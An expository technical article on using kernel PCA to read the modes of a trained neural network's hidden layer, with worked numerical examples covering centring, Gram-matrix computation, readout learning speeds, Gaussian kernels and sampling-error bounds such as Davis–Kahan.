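# Kernel PCA of a trained network's hidden representation: what the modes show and when they can be trusted

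## What does the covariance of a hidden representation describe?

Kernel principal component analysis of a hidden representation describes how a trained neural network spreads out its inputs. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, records the numbers that one layer produces for each input, and finds the directions in which those numbers vary most. Researchers read these directions, ordered from most variation to least, as a description of what the network learned in training. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) claims only that, in work on language models, the method brings out the dominant directions and so gives researchers a starting point for hypotheses, which they then have to test.

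### A layer as a cloud of points

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. For a given input, each unit produces one number, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, the numerical parameters that connect one layer to the next, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024), in *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, split a network at its last hidden layer. The part up to and including that layer is a map Φ, called the representation, which turns an input x into a vector of p activations, one for each unit. The rest is a linear readout with weights W and a constant b, so the output is f(x) = WᵀΦ(x) + b. Researchers can also study the representation at an earlier layer, but the rest of the network is then usually not linear, so they have to fit a linear readout separately if they want one.

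The readout can only weigh and add what the layer supplies, so the harder part of the task is forming the representation. Nam and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They froze the hidden layers of a five-layer convolutional network (a type built for images) at their random starting values and trained only the readout. The network then needed about 1,000 units in its last hidden layer to fit every training image. When they trained all the layers, 20 units were enough.

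A layer of p units maps each input to a point in p-dimensional space. The point's coordinates are the units' activations, and n inputs form a cloud of n points. The mean is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance is a p by p matrix that describes its shape. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one unit, the average squared distance of its activation from its mean. Each off-diagonal entry measures how far two units' activations rise and fall together.

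Most clouds are longer in some directions than in others, and the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ are the axes of the cloud. An eigenvector is a direction v that Σ scales without turning, so Σv = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. λ is also the variance of the cloud along v. The first eigenvector points in the direction of greatest variance, the second in the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on through all p dimensions. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called a mode. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the units, so dividing an eigenvalue by this total gives its mode's share of the variance.

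Suppose that a layer has two units and that four inputs, A, B, C and D, produce the activations (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5). The mean is (4, 4), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each unit has variance 5, and the covariance between them is 4. The first mode points along (1, 1), the direction in which both units rise together, and has eigenvalue 9. The second points along (1, −1), the direction in which one unit rises as the other falls, and has eigenvalue 1. The first mode accounts for 90% of the variance and separates A from B, while the second separates C from D. Both modes combine the two units, and someone who looked only at the units' variances, which are equal, would miss this structure.

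Nam and colleagues do not subtract the mean, so the leading item in their list is typically a constant across inputs. It reflects where the cloud is located and does not distinguish between inputs. The usual covariance is centred, meaning the mean is subtracted, which removes this item.

### Population and sample

The word "covariance" covers two different objects. Sriperumbudur and Sterge (2017), in *Approximate Kernel PCA Using Random Features*, define them side by side. The population covariance is an average over every input that could occur, each with its probability:

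Σ = E[(Φ(x) − μ)(Φ(x) − μ)ᵀ], where μ = E[Φ(x)].

Researchers can almost never compute it, because they do not have every input. They have n of them, x₁ to xₙ, and from these they compute the sample covariance:

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Φ(xᵢ) − μ̂)(Φ(xᵢ) − μ̂)ᵀ,

where μ̂ is the mean of the n vectors and Σᵢ means a sum over the inputs. A population mode comes from Σ and a sample mode from Σ̂.

"Population" has no meaning until someone states which distribution the inputs come from. A language model, for example, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces one vector of activations for every position in the sequence. The inputs are then positions in texts, and a researcher has to decide which ones to count. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first mode of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, held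 97% of the variance at a middle layer. When they excluded the first position of each text, the share fell to 3%, although the weights were the same. Most of that mode came from a few extreme activations at the start of each text, so a description of the model based on it would mainly have described first positions. The same exclusion made little difference to Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, whose first mode still held 99.7%. No single correction works for every model, so a report of a large first mode is hard to interpret unless it also gives the inputs.

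Σ is also defined for one fixed set of weights. Φ changes with every step of training, and retraining from different random starting weights gives a different Φ and a different covariance. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) treats the network as fixed at each moment of training and describes the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions at that moment. Collecting more inputs brings Σ̂ closer to the Σ of one particular network, but it doesn't show whether a retrained network would have similar modes.

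### Why the name is kernel PCA

Everything so far is ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes of a cloud of points. The word "kernel" comes from a second way of describing the same points.

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are, where that number must equal the inner product of two vectors that some map assigns to the inputs. (The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results.) Any layer of a network supplies such a function:

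k(x, x') = Φ(x)·Φ(x').

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, call this the feature kernel of the layer and interpret its values as measuring how similar the layer's features are for each pair of inputs in a dataset. In the two-unit example, once the mean is subtracted, the kernel is −18 for A and B, which lie on opposite sides of the centre, and 0 for A and C, which lie in perpendicular directions from it.

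Schölkopf, Smola and Müller introduced kernel PCA in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (1998), having first described it in a 1996 technical report of the same title. They wanted principal components of quantities that depend nonlinearly on the input, such as all the products of five pixels in a 16 by 16 image. There are about ten billion such products, too many to list for each image. But PCA needs only the inner products between points, and for this choice of Φ the inner product of two images is (x·y)⁵, up to how one counts repeated products. A computer can calculate this quickly from the original pixels. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a linear classifier using 2,048 of these nonlinear components had a test error of 4.0%, compared with 8.6% at best using ordinary principal components of the pixels.

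Schölkopf and colleagues chose their kernel in advance and described choosing the right kernel for a given task as an open problem. A trained layer also has a kernel, but it comes from training, which is why its modes are of interest. The analysis uses no labels or other information about the task, so any trace of the task in the modes must have come from Φ.

The 1998 method was designed to avoid computing Φ(x), but in a network Φ(x) is a list of p numbers that the researcher can record. Running ordinary PCA on these activations is equivalent to running kernel PCA on the inputs with the learned kernel. Sriperumbudur and Sterge show this for finite feature maps (theirs are random, but the argument does not depend on that). Any direction v in activation space defines a function of the input, f(x) = v·Φ(x), whose variance over the inputs is vᵀΣv. Finding the direction along which the activations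 vary most is therefore the same as finding the function, among those with v of length one, that varies most across inputs.

A mode is both a direction among the units and a function that gives every input a score. We call this function the mode function once the scores are centred and scaled to unit variance. The scores are usually more informative than the direction, because a reader can see which inputs score high or low but can make little sense of a direction in a space of a thousand units. Describing modes as functions also lets us compute them from the Gram matrix, the n by n table of kernel values between inputs.

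### What the modes can show about training

In practice, "seeing what training learned" can mean finding which distinctions between inputs account for most of the variance. A researcher sorts the inputs by their score on a leading mode and looks for what changes from one end to the other, perhaps the digit in an image or the position of a word. The name the researcher gives the mode is an interpretation, because the eigendecomposition supplies only the scores.

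The covariance can also show how many distinctions the representation makes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts the modes needed to reach a set share of the variance, such as 98%, and tracks that count over training. The count depends on the threshold. In the two-unit example, one mode is enough for 90%, but 98% requires both. Nam and colleagues instead use the effective dimension, which needs no threshold. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares, and it equals p when all p modes are the same size and 1 when a single mode holds all the variance. For shares of 90% and 10%, it is about 1.4.

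A ranking or count of modes is hard to relate to training without a baseline, and the natural baseline is the same network before training. Nam and colleagues made this comparison with a convolutional network on MNIST whose last hidden layer had 1,024 units. The effective dimension was 118.8 with the hidden layers at their random starting values and 11.2 after all layers were trained, close to the number of digit classes. (They set the constant component aside and then count it as one dimension. A centred covariance should have about nine large modes, because nine directions are enough to separate ten class averages.) The readout used all 1,024 modes of the untrained representation but only about ten of the trained one.

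This change is dramatic, but the evidence that it explains why the trained network works is weaker. Both versions fitted the training images perfectly and did reasonably well on new ones. Göring and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, where there is no rule that could carry over to new inputs. The eigenvalues of the last layer's kernel followed qualitatively similar patterns with true and shuffled labels, both for image classification and for an artificial task. A change in the modes is good evidence that training reorganised the representation, but it doesn't show whether the reorganisation was useful.

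How useful any such reading is depends on whether the sample mode is also a population mode, and whether that population mode matters for what the network computes.

The first arises because, as *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) points out, researchers observe the sample covariance in practice. Replacing input A in the two-unit example with an input whose activations are (7, 3) would turn the first mode by about 28 degrees and reduce its share from 90% to 76%, without any change to the network. That example has only four inputs. With tens of thousands, Nam and colleagues found that using much smaller subsets made no meaningful difference to their measures, though they warn that the estimates get worse for modes with small eigenvalues. How far a sample mode can differ from the true mode depends on the number of inputs and on the spectral gap, the distance from its eigenvalue to the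 nearest other one.

Knowing Σ exactly would not answer the second question. If the readout in the original example subtracts the second unit from the first, the outputs for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 2 and −2. The mode with 90% of the variance has no effect on the output, and the mode with 10% determines all of it. *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (2013), which used kernel PCA to score representations, treats a representation as poor when what the task needs varies only along the smallest components. But if the readout adds the two units instead, the covariance stays the same, while the outputs become 14, 2, 8 and 8 and depend only on the large mode.

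## How are the modes computed from a finite set of inputs?

For fixed weights and inputs, the modes come from a single matrix decomposition that standard numerical libraries provide. Most of the decisions that change the modes look minor, such as whether to subtract the mean.

### The algorithm

The researcher runs the n inputs through the network and stores the chosen layer's activations in a p × n matrix, with one column for each input. (A convolutional layer produces a stack of two-dimensional grids, which Nam and colleagues flatten into one long vector.) The researcher then subtracts the sample mean μ̂ from every column, which gives a centred matrix X.

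The singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes X as a sum of simple pieces:

X = Σₖ sₖ ûₖ v̂ₖᵀ.

Each ûₖ is a direction among the p units, each v̂ₖ is a list of n numbers, one for each input, and the singular value sₖ is the size of the piece. The ûₖ have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the v̂ₖ. Since Σ̂ = XXᵀ/n, the ûₖ are the eigenvectors of the sample covariance, and the eigenvalues are

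λ̂ₖ = sₖ²/n.

The mode function of the k-th mode is

êₖ(x) = ûₖ·(Φ(x) − μ̂)/√λ̂ₖ,

which has mean zero and variance one over the n inputs. Its sign is arbitrary, because −ûₖ is an eigenvector too, so the high and low ends of a mode can swap between two runs of the same analysis.

Suppose a layer has two units and that inputs A, B, C and D produce the activations (13, 11), (13, 9), (7, 11) and (7, 9). The mean is (10, 10). After centring, the first unit takes the values ±3 and the second ±1, in all four combinations. The singular values of X are 6 and 2, so the eigenvalues are 36/4 = 9 and 4/4 = 1. The first mode is the first unit and separates A and B from C and D. The second mode is the second unit and separates A and C from B and D. A fifth input with activations (16, 10) would score (16 − 10)/3 = 2 on the first mode and 0 on the second.

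Papers scale the eigenvalues differently. The algorithm in Nam and colleagues' paper omits the 1/n and would give 36 and 4 here. *SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2025) divides by n − 1, which would give 12 and 1.33. The scaling doesn't change each mode's share of the variance or the effective dimension, because the factor cancels. It does affect comparisons of the eigenvalues themselves, since sₖ² grows in proportion to the number of inputs even if the representation stays the same.

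Rounding error can also hide small modes. Numbers in 32-bit arithmetic carry about seven significant digits, and forming the covariance squares the singular values, so a covariance computed in 32-bit loses any mode whose eigenvalue is less than about a ten-millionth of the largest. Delisle and Tan ran their language model in 32-bit arithmetic but computed the covariance in 64-bit. Applying the SVD directly to X avoids squaring the singular values.

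### What centring removes

If the researcher skips the subtraction, the same procedure decomposes the second-moment matrix, which is the covariance plus an extra term for the mean:

(1/n) Σᵢ Φ(xᵢ)Φ(xᵢ)ᵀ = Σ̂ + μ̂μ̂ᵀ.

In the example, this matrix has 109 and 101 on the diagonal and 100 off it, and its eigenvalues are about 205.1 and 4.9. The first direction, (0.72, 0.69), is about one degree away from the direction of the mean and accounts for 97.7% of the total. The four inputs score 17.0, 15.6, 12.7 and 11.3 along it, so it mostly measures how far the cloud lies from the origin. The second direction, (0.69, −0.72), mixes the two units almost equally. Neither centred mode is among these uncentred directions.

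Real networks often have means this large. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) examined models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. In the four models with the largest means, the first uncentred direction matched the mean to four decimal places. Nam and colleagues measured how close the first uncentred function was to a constant, on a scale where 1 is an exact match, and found values above 0.95 in every experiment except a one-dimensional toy problem.

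Subtracting the mean before computing the modes takes very little compute and avoids the error that can come from running the uncentred analysis and dropping its first mode. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* describes the first centred mode as the direction with the second-largest variance in the raw vectors. That is a fair approximation when the mean is nearly at right angles to the leading centred mode, as it was in the models that paper studied. It fails in the two-unit example, where the first uncentred function matches a constant to 0.99, but dropping it leaves an eigenvalue of 4.9 and a mixed direction instead of 9 and the first unit.

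The mean can also change during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the unembedding matrix, the final weights that turn activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, at saved stages of training in Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. The average row of this matrix grew after early training and lined up with the matrix's first singular direction. The same algebra applies to activations, so someone who tracked an uncentred first mode over training could mistake a growing mean for a newly learned distinction between inputs.

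Centring removes only what all the inputs share. Delisle and Tan computed the centred covariance of 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a smaller model from the same family, using 88 articles as input. The first mode still held 93% of the variance at layer 4, compared with about 4% in versions of the model with random weights. A mode that still dominates after centring reflects a real difference between inputs, but it may only be the difference between a few extreme inputs and the rest, as with the first positions in Llama-3.1-8B.

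In some analyses, the mean is part of the signal. *HeadEdit* (2026), which tries to control when a language model calls an external tool, starts from differences between paired activations. The mean of these differences is the average effect of the behaviour, so subtracting it can discard what the researcher wants. The eight leading centred directions captured only 43.0% of the squared length of the mean direction for a Llama model, compared with 79.6% for a Gemma model. *HeadEdit* therefore added the mean as a separate direction for the Llama model. Centring is the right choice for describing how inputs differ from one another, but μ̂ is worth storing alongside the modes.

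### Working with inputs instead of units

The covariance XXᵀ/n compares units and the centred Gram matrix XᵀX compares inputs, but both contain the same modes. If XXᵀu = s²u, multiplying by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = s²(Xᵀu). The two matrices therefore have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to the factor of n. Kowsher and colleagues prove the same equivalence for hidden representations, with n − 1 in place of n.

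In the example, the centred Gram matrix has 10 along its diagonal. The entry for A and B is 8, for A and C it is −8, and for A and D it is −10. Multiplying the first row by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 10 + 8 + 8 + 10 = 36, and the other rows give 36, −36 and −36, so (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 36. The other eigenvalues are 4, 0 and 0. Dividing the nonzero eigenvalues by n = 4 recovers 9 and 1. An input's score on mode k is its entry in the kth eigenvector multiplied by √n, or êₖ(xᵢ) = √n v̂ᵢₖ.

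The covariance takes less computation to decompose than the Gram matrix when there are more inputs than units, and more when there are fewer. Sriperumbudur and Sterge give the computation for the eigendecomposition as proportional to the cube of the number of inputs for the Gram matrix and to the cube of the number of features for the covariance. Nam and colleagues study networks with 512 units in the last hidden layer and 50,000 training images. The covariance then has about 262,000 entries and takes up 2 megabytes in 64-bit arithmetic, while the Gram matrix has 2.5 billion and takes up 20 gigabytes. In early layers, the Gram matrix can be smaller. The first block of one of their image networks has 65,536 units, so with 10,000 images the Gram matrix would be about 43 times smaller than the covariance.

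Both routes find at most min(p, n − 1) modes with non-zero eigenvalues. The limit is n − 1 rather than n because the centred columns sum to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the others. For example, 100 inputs to a layer of 1,000 units give at most 99 such modes. The other 901 or more directions have zero variance in the sample, whatever their variance in the population.

The Gram matrix can also be centred without access to Φ:

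k_c(x, x') = k(x, x') − meanᵢ k(xᵢ, x') − meanⱼ k(x, xⱼ) + meanᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the means run over the n inputs in the sample. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) gives this correction in matrix form and also shows that the average of all n² entries of the uncentred Gram matrix equals the squared length of the mean. That gives a quick check on how much the mean would dominate. In the example it is 200, against a total variance of 10.

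### Scores for new inputs

An eigenvector of the Gram matrix contains scores only for the inputs in the sample. The Nyström formula extends them to any other input x by comparing it with each input in the sample:

êₖ(x) = (1/(√n λ̂ₖ)) Σᵢ v̂ᵢₖ k_c(x, xᵢ).

For the fifth input in the example, the centred kernel values with A, B, C and D are 18, 18, −18 and −18. The first eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½), so the weighted sum of these values is 36. Dividing by √4 × 9 = 18 gives a score of 2, the same as before. With a linear kernel the two formulas always agree, and the one that uses ûₖ is more convenient because it doesn't require keeping all n activation vectors.

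The formula also makes clear what the sample modes are estimates of. Bengio, Delalleau and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Eigenfunctions Links Spectral Embedding and Kernel PCA*, compare an operator defined on the whole population with its sample version. An operator here is a rule that turns one function of the input into another. If q is the distribution of the inputs, the population version is

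(Gf)(x) = ∫ k_c(x, x') f(x') q(x') dx',

where k_c now uses the population mean. The new value at x is an average of f over all inputs, weighted by their similarity to x. The population mode functions are the functions that this averaging only rescales, so Geₖ = λₖeₖ, with the same eigenvalues as Σ. The sample version replaces the integral with an average over the n inputs:

(Gₙf)(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k_c(x, xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

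Bengio and colleagues prove that the Nyström functions are exact eigenfunctions of Gₙ. They also prove that if these functions converge as n grows, their limits are eigenfunctions of G. The second result assumes convergence and doesn't establish how many inputs are enough.

One test of the Nyström formula used 698 synthetic face images and four related methods for placing images on a two-dimensional map. The formula predicted the position of a face left out of the sample, and this prediction was compared with the face's position when it was included. In most cases the error was no larger than the shift caused by replacing about 2% of the sample with other faces. This suggests that the formula adds little error of its own, although the test used raw images rather than the activations of a trained network.

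The mode functions are exactly uncorrelated on the inputs used to compute them, but only approximately uncorrelated on other inputs, and the weak modes are the worst affected. Nam and colleagues encountered this problem when they used test images to measure how much of the correct labelling the modes of an 18-layer image network could express. The measure cannot exceed 1 for uncorrelated functions, but it did on the test images. They fixed this by making the functions orthogonal again on those images, starting with the largest mode so that the better-estimated functions changed least.

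### What an eigenvalue means for a readout

Each eigenvalue is the variance along its mode. It also determines how quickly a linear readout learns to use that mode, provided the representation stays frozen.

Let the readout be f(x) = w·(Φ(x) − μ) + b, let f* be the target function, and let the loss be ½E[(f(x) − f*(x))²]. Write wₖ for the component of w along mode k. This component contributes wₖ√λₖ eₖ(x) to the output, because the activations vary along the mode with standard deviation √λₖ. Call the coefficient aₖ = wₖ√λₖ, and let cₖ = E[f*(x)eₖ(x)] be the part of the target that lies along the mode. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the weight changes at the rate

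dwₖ/dt = −η√λₖ(aₖ − cₖ),

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying by √λₖ gives daₖ/dt = −ηλₖ(aₖ − cₖ), and starting from zero weights the solution is

aₖ(t) = cₖ(1 − exp(−ηλₖt)).

The eigenvalue λₖ appears as two factors of √λₖ. One scales the gradient that the error produces, and the other scales the effect of each weight change on the output, so both are larger along a large mode.

With η = 0.01, the readout learns half of the target's component along the mode with eigenvalue 9 by time 7.7, and 99% of it by time 51. For the mode with eigenvalue 1, it learns only 40% by time 51, half by time 69, and 99% by time 461. If training stops early, the output is therefore missing most of the part of the target along modes with small eigenvalues. However, cₖ may be zero even for a mode with a large eigenvalue.

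Nam and colleagues give this formula for uncentred modes, which apply to a readout that takes the raw activations and has no constant term. In the example, the speeds would then depend on 205.1 and 4.9 instead of 9 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. That limit is 0.22 for the centred activations but just under 0.01 for the raw ones, so the learning rate used above would be too large for the raw activations. The published formula is correct only if the loss includes the ½, because their derivation starts from a loss without it and drops a factor of 2 in the last step. Their algorithm also omits the 1/n from the eigenvalues, which would make every predicted time too short by a factor of n.

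The formula describes all of training only if the readout is the only part that learns. When the hidden layers also train, Nam and colleagues interpret the eigenvalues at a given moment as describing what would happen if someone froze the hidden layers then and retrained the readout from zero.

### Linear and Gaussian kernels

Everything above uses the linear kernel on the activations, the plain inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x'). Some researchers put a second kernel on top of the activations, usually a Gaussian one:

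k(x, x') = exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x')‖²/(2σ²)).

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for two inputs with identical activations and falls towards 0 as their activations move apart. Montavon, Braun and Müller used it in their 2011 study, *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*. Any kernel is an inner product under some feature map, so applying a Gaussian kernel to the activations amounts to adding another nonlinear map after the layer. The resulting modes describe the layer and that extra map together.

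The choice of the scale σ changes the result. The table gives each mode's share of the variance for the four inputs in the example, after centring.

| Kernel on the activations | A, B against C, D | A, C against B, D | A, D against B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Gaussian, σ = 30 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian, σ = 3 | 79.6% | 11.6% | 8.8% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% |

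When σ is much larger than the distances between the inputs, the Gaussian kernel nearly reproduces the linear modes. When σ is small, the kernel treats each input as similar only to itself, and the modes' shares become more equal whatever the network has learned. The number of large modes found with a Gaussian kernel therefore depends partly on σ.

The last column contains a mode that the linear kernel cannot produce. It groups A with D and B with C, which are opposite corners of a rectangle, and no weighted sum of the two units separates those pairs. Two units give at most two linear modes, but a Gaussian kernel can give up to n − 1 regardless of the number of units. This can help show whether a distinction is present in the activations in any form, since later layers may be able to extract it. But the network's linear readout cannot use a mode like the one in the last column, and the learning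 times above don't apply to it. The linear kernel is the right one for questions about what the readout receives, and it has no scale to tune.

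## When does a sample mode stand for a population mode?

A researcher who decomposes Σ̂ may want to draw one of three conclusions about Σ, each harder to establish than the last. The first is that the eigenvalues of Σ̂ are close to those of Σ. The second is that a block of sample modes spans nearly the same subspace as the corresponding population modes. The third is that a single sample mode points in nearly the same direction as a single population mode, and anyone who names a mode relies on this.

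The guarantees for all three assume that the n inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution, and that training ended before anyone drew them, so that Φ does not depend on the sample. Reusing the training images or taking many positions from the same text breaks these assumptions. Even with independent inputs, the guarantees weaken when the number of units is comparable to n.

Suppose a layer has four units and population eigenvalues of 10, 4, 3.8 and 0.5, and a researcher records n = 1,000 inputs.

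### How wrong the sample covariance is

The usual measure of the error is the operator norm of the difference between the two matrices. For covariances this has a simple meaning, the largest error in the variance along any direction u of length one:

‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ = maxᵤ |uᵀΣ̂u − uᵀΣu|.

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, worked out how large this error is on average. For Gaussian data,

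E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≍ λ₁ · max(√(r/n), r/n), where r = tr(Σ)/λ₁.

Here ≍ means the two sides agree up to constant factors, and r is the effective rank, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the example the total variance is 18.3, so r = 1.83 and the rate is 10 × √(1.83/1000) ≈ 0.43. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so 0.43 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The calculations below use 0.4 for the error.

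Older bounds use the number of units p in place of the effective rank r. They are sharp when all the eigenvalues are equal, but they exaggerate the error when a few modes dominate. With 1,000 units and eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1000, the effective rank is 7.5. For n = 10,000 inputs, √(r/n) is 0.027, while √(p/n) is 0.32. A wide layer therefore doesn't need a proportionally large sample if most of its variance lies in a few directions.

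The effective rank is also the reciprocal of the first mode's share of the variance. For the Llama-3.1-8B activations that Delisle and Tan analysed, the effective rank was about 1.03 with the first position of each text included and about 33 without it.

The low value does not mean that the first mode was easy to estimate. The upper bound also holds for many sub-Gaussian distributions, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a Gaussian with the same variance. A mode that gets its variance from a few extreme inputs is far from meeting this condition, so the constants in the theorem guarantee little for it.

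### Eigenvalues do not need a gap

Weyl's inequality turns the covariance error into a guarantee for every eigenvalue:

|λ̂ₖ − λₖ| ≤ ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖.

The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the greatest variance along any direction, so if no direction's variance changes by more than 0.4, λ₁ cannot either. A similar argument over subspaces gives the same bound for the other eigenvalues. In the example, the sample eigenvalues must lie within 0.4 of 10, 4, 3.8 and 0.5, even though 4 and 3.8 are nearly equal.

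The guarantee is weak for small eigenvalues, since it allows 0.5 to come out anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The standard error gives a better idea of the typical mistake. For a well-separated mode with large n, it is approximately

λₖ√((κₖ − 1)/n),

where κₖ is the average fourth power of the mode function's scores. Gaussian scores have κ = 3, which gives λₖ√(2/n). In the example the standard errors are then 0.45, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.02.

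This formula also shows that extreme inputs make the eigenvalue estimate less precise. Suppose one input in 1,000 accounts for nearly all of a mode's variance. Then κ is about 1,000, and with 10,000 inputs the standard error is 32% of the eigenvalue, compared with 1.4% for Gaussian scores. The error is this large because the sample contains only about ten of the extreme inputs. A researcher can estimate κ from the scores, but the estimate will be too low if the sample happens to miss the extreme inputs.

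### Why directions need a gap

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a sample mode can turn away from the population mode. The version from 1970 is awkward to use because it requires a gap between population eigenvalues and sample eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only a gap in the population. For a single mode,

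sin θₖ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gapₖ,

where θₖ is the angle between v̂ₖ and vₖ, and gapₖ is the distance from λₖ to the nearest other population eigenvalue.

The gap is in the denominator because a mixture of two modes with similar eigenvalues is almost an eigenvector already. To see this, start from the equation for the sample mode, Σ̂v̂ₖ = λ̂ₖv̂ₖ, and rearrange it:

(Σ − λₖ)v̂ₖ = (λ̂ₖ − λₖ)v̂ₖ − (Σ̂ − Σ)v̂ₖ.

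Weyl's inequality bounds the length of the first term on the right by ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖. The second term has the same bound, so the right side has length at most 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖. On the left, Σ − λₖ removes the part of v̂ₖ along vₖ and multiplies the part along every other vⱼ by λⱼ − λₖ. The sum of those other parts has length sin θₖ, and each multiplier is at least gapₖ in absolute value, so the left side has length at least gapₖ × sin θₖ. Combining the two bounds and dividing by gapₖ gives the theorem.

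Mode 1 has an eigenvalue gap of 6, so the sine of the angle between the sample and population modes is at most 2 × 0.4/6 = 0.13, which puts the angle below 8 degrees. The eigenvalues of modes 2 and 3 are only 0.2 apart. The bound for these modes is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which doesn't limit the angle, because a sine can't exceed 1.

If we know only that the error is at most 0.4, no proof can guarantee that sample modes 2 and 3 are close to the population modes. An error of 0.1 can make both variances 3.9 by lowering the variance along mode 2 and raising it along mode 3. The cloud is then circular in that plane, so every direction in it is an eigenvector. Any further error, however small, can then make any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane the sample modes. Yu and colleagues use a similar example to show that their constant is the best possible. Once the error reaches half the gap, the sample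 subspace can be at right angles to the population one.

The plane that contains modes 2 and 3 is much better determined, because mixing them with each other doesn't move it. Two subspaces of dimension d have d principal angles between them, which are all zero when the subspaces coincide. For a block of d modes, Yu and colleagues prove that

√(Σᵢ sin²θᵢ) ≤ 2√d ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap,

where the gap is now the distance from the block to the nearest eigenvalue outside it. (They also give an alternative numerator, which is smaller in some cases.) The block of modes 2 and 3 runs from 3.8 to 4, and the nearest eigenvalue outside it is 0.5, so the gap is 3.3 and the bound is 2 × √2 × 0.4/3.3 = 0.34.

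*Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) restates a lemma showing that the factor √d is unnecessary for a block that starts with the first mode, if only the largest angle matters. For the space spanned by the first three modes, the sine of the largest angle between the sample and population versions is then at most 0.8/3.3 = 0.24.

A sample mode can still be correct when the bound is above 1, because the error might fall entirely along the population modes, changing their variances without turning them. But if two population eigenvalues are exactly equal, their individual modes have no correct directions, because Σ defines only the plane they span and not the axes within it.

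### How far modes usually turn

The Davis–Kahan bound covers the worst error of a given size. For a typical error, a first-order approximation is more informative. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, derived it for climate data, where researchers call modes empirical orthogonal functions. In their approximation, the expected squared component of sample mode k along population mode j is

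λₖλⱼ / (n(λₖ − λⱼ)²).

This quantity is often called leakage. The numerator comes from the sample covariance between the two modes' scores, which is zero in the population but has variance λₖλⱼ/n in a Gaussian sample. The denominator is the squared difference between the two eigenvalues. Summing the leakage over all other modes and taking the square root gives a typical sine, which the table compares with the bound.

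| Mode or block | Gap | Davis–Kahan bound | Typical sine, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 3 together | 3.3 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The approximation holds only when the leakage is small, so 0.62 is not a reliable value here. A direct calculation for this pair gives the difference between the sample variance along population mode 2 and that along population mode 3. In a Gaussian sample, this difference averages 0.2, with a standard error of 0.25. It is negative in about 21% of samples, and in those samples the mode ranked second lies closer to population mode 3 than to population mode 2.

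Climate researchers have long used a simpler check, which Gerald North and colleagues proposed in 1982. It compares the gap with the standard error of the eigenvalue, λ√(2/n). For the eigenvalue of 4, the standard error is 0.18, almost as large as the gap of 0.2, so modes 2 and 3 are likely to be mixed. Quadrelli and colleagues describe a version in which eigenvalues with overlapping error bars form an "effective multiplet", and a researcher should not cut off the list of modes in the middle of one. In the university lecture notes *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Gille similarly recommends treating such modes as a coupled pair, which can still be meaningful.

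A sample mode can pass the check and still be only a rough estimate of the population mode. Quadrelli and colleagues calculate that when the error bars of the first two modes only just separate, and the other eigenvalues are far away, the expected cosine between the sample mode and the population mode is about 0.94, an angle of about 20 degrees. In the example, modes 2 and 3 would reach this point with about 3,000 inputs, but reducing the typical sine of the angle to 0.1 would take about 38,000.

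The check also has to use sample eigenvalues, which tend to be further apart than the population ones. Quadrelli and colleagues note that sampling tends to inflate the largest eigenvalues and shrink the smallest. In the example, the gap between the second and third sample eigenvalues averages about 0.36 for Gaussian data, almost twice the true gap, and the error bars would not overlap in nearly half of all samples. Narrowly passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the modes are distinct.

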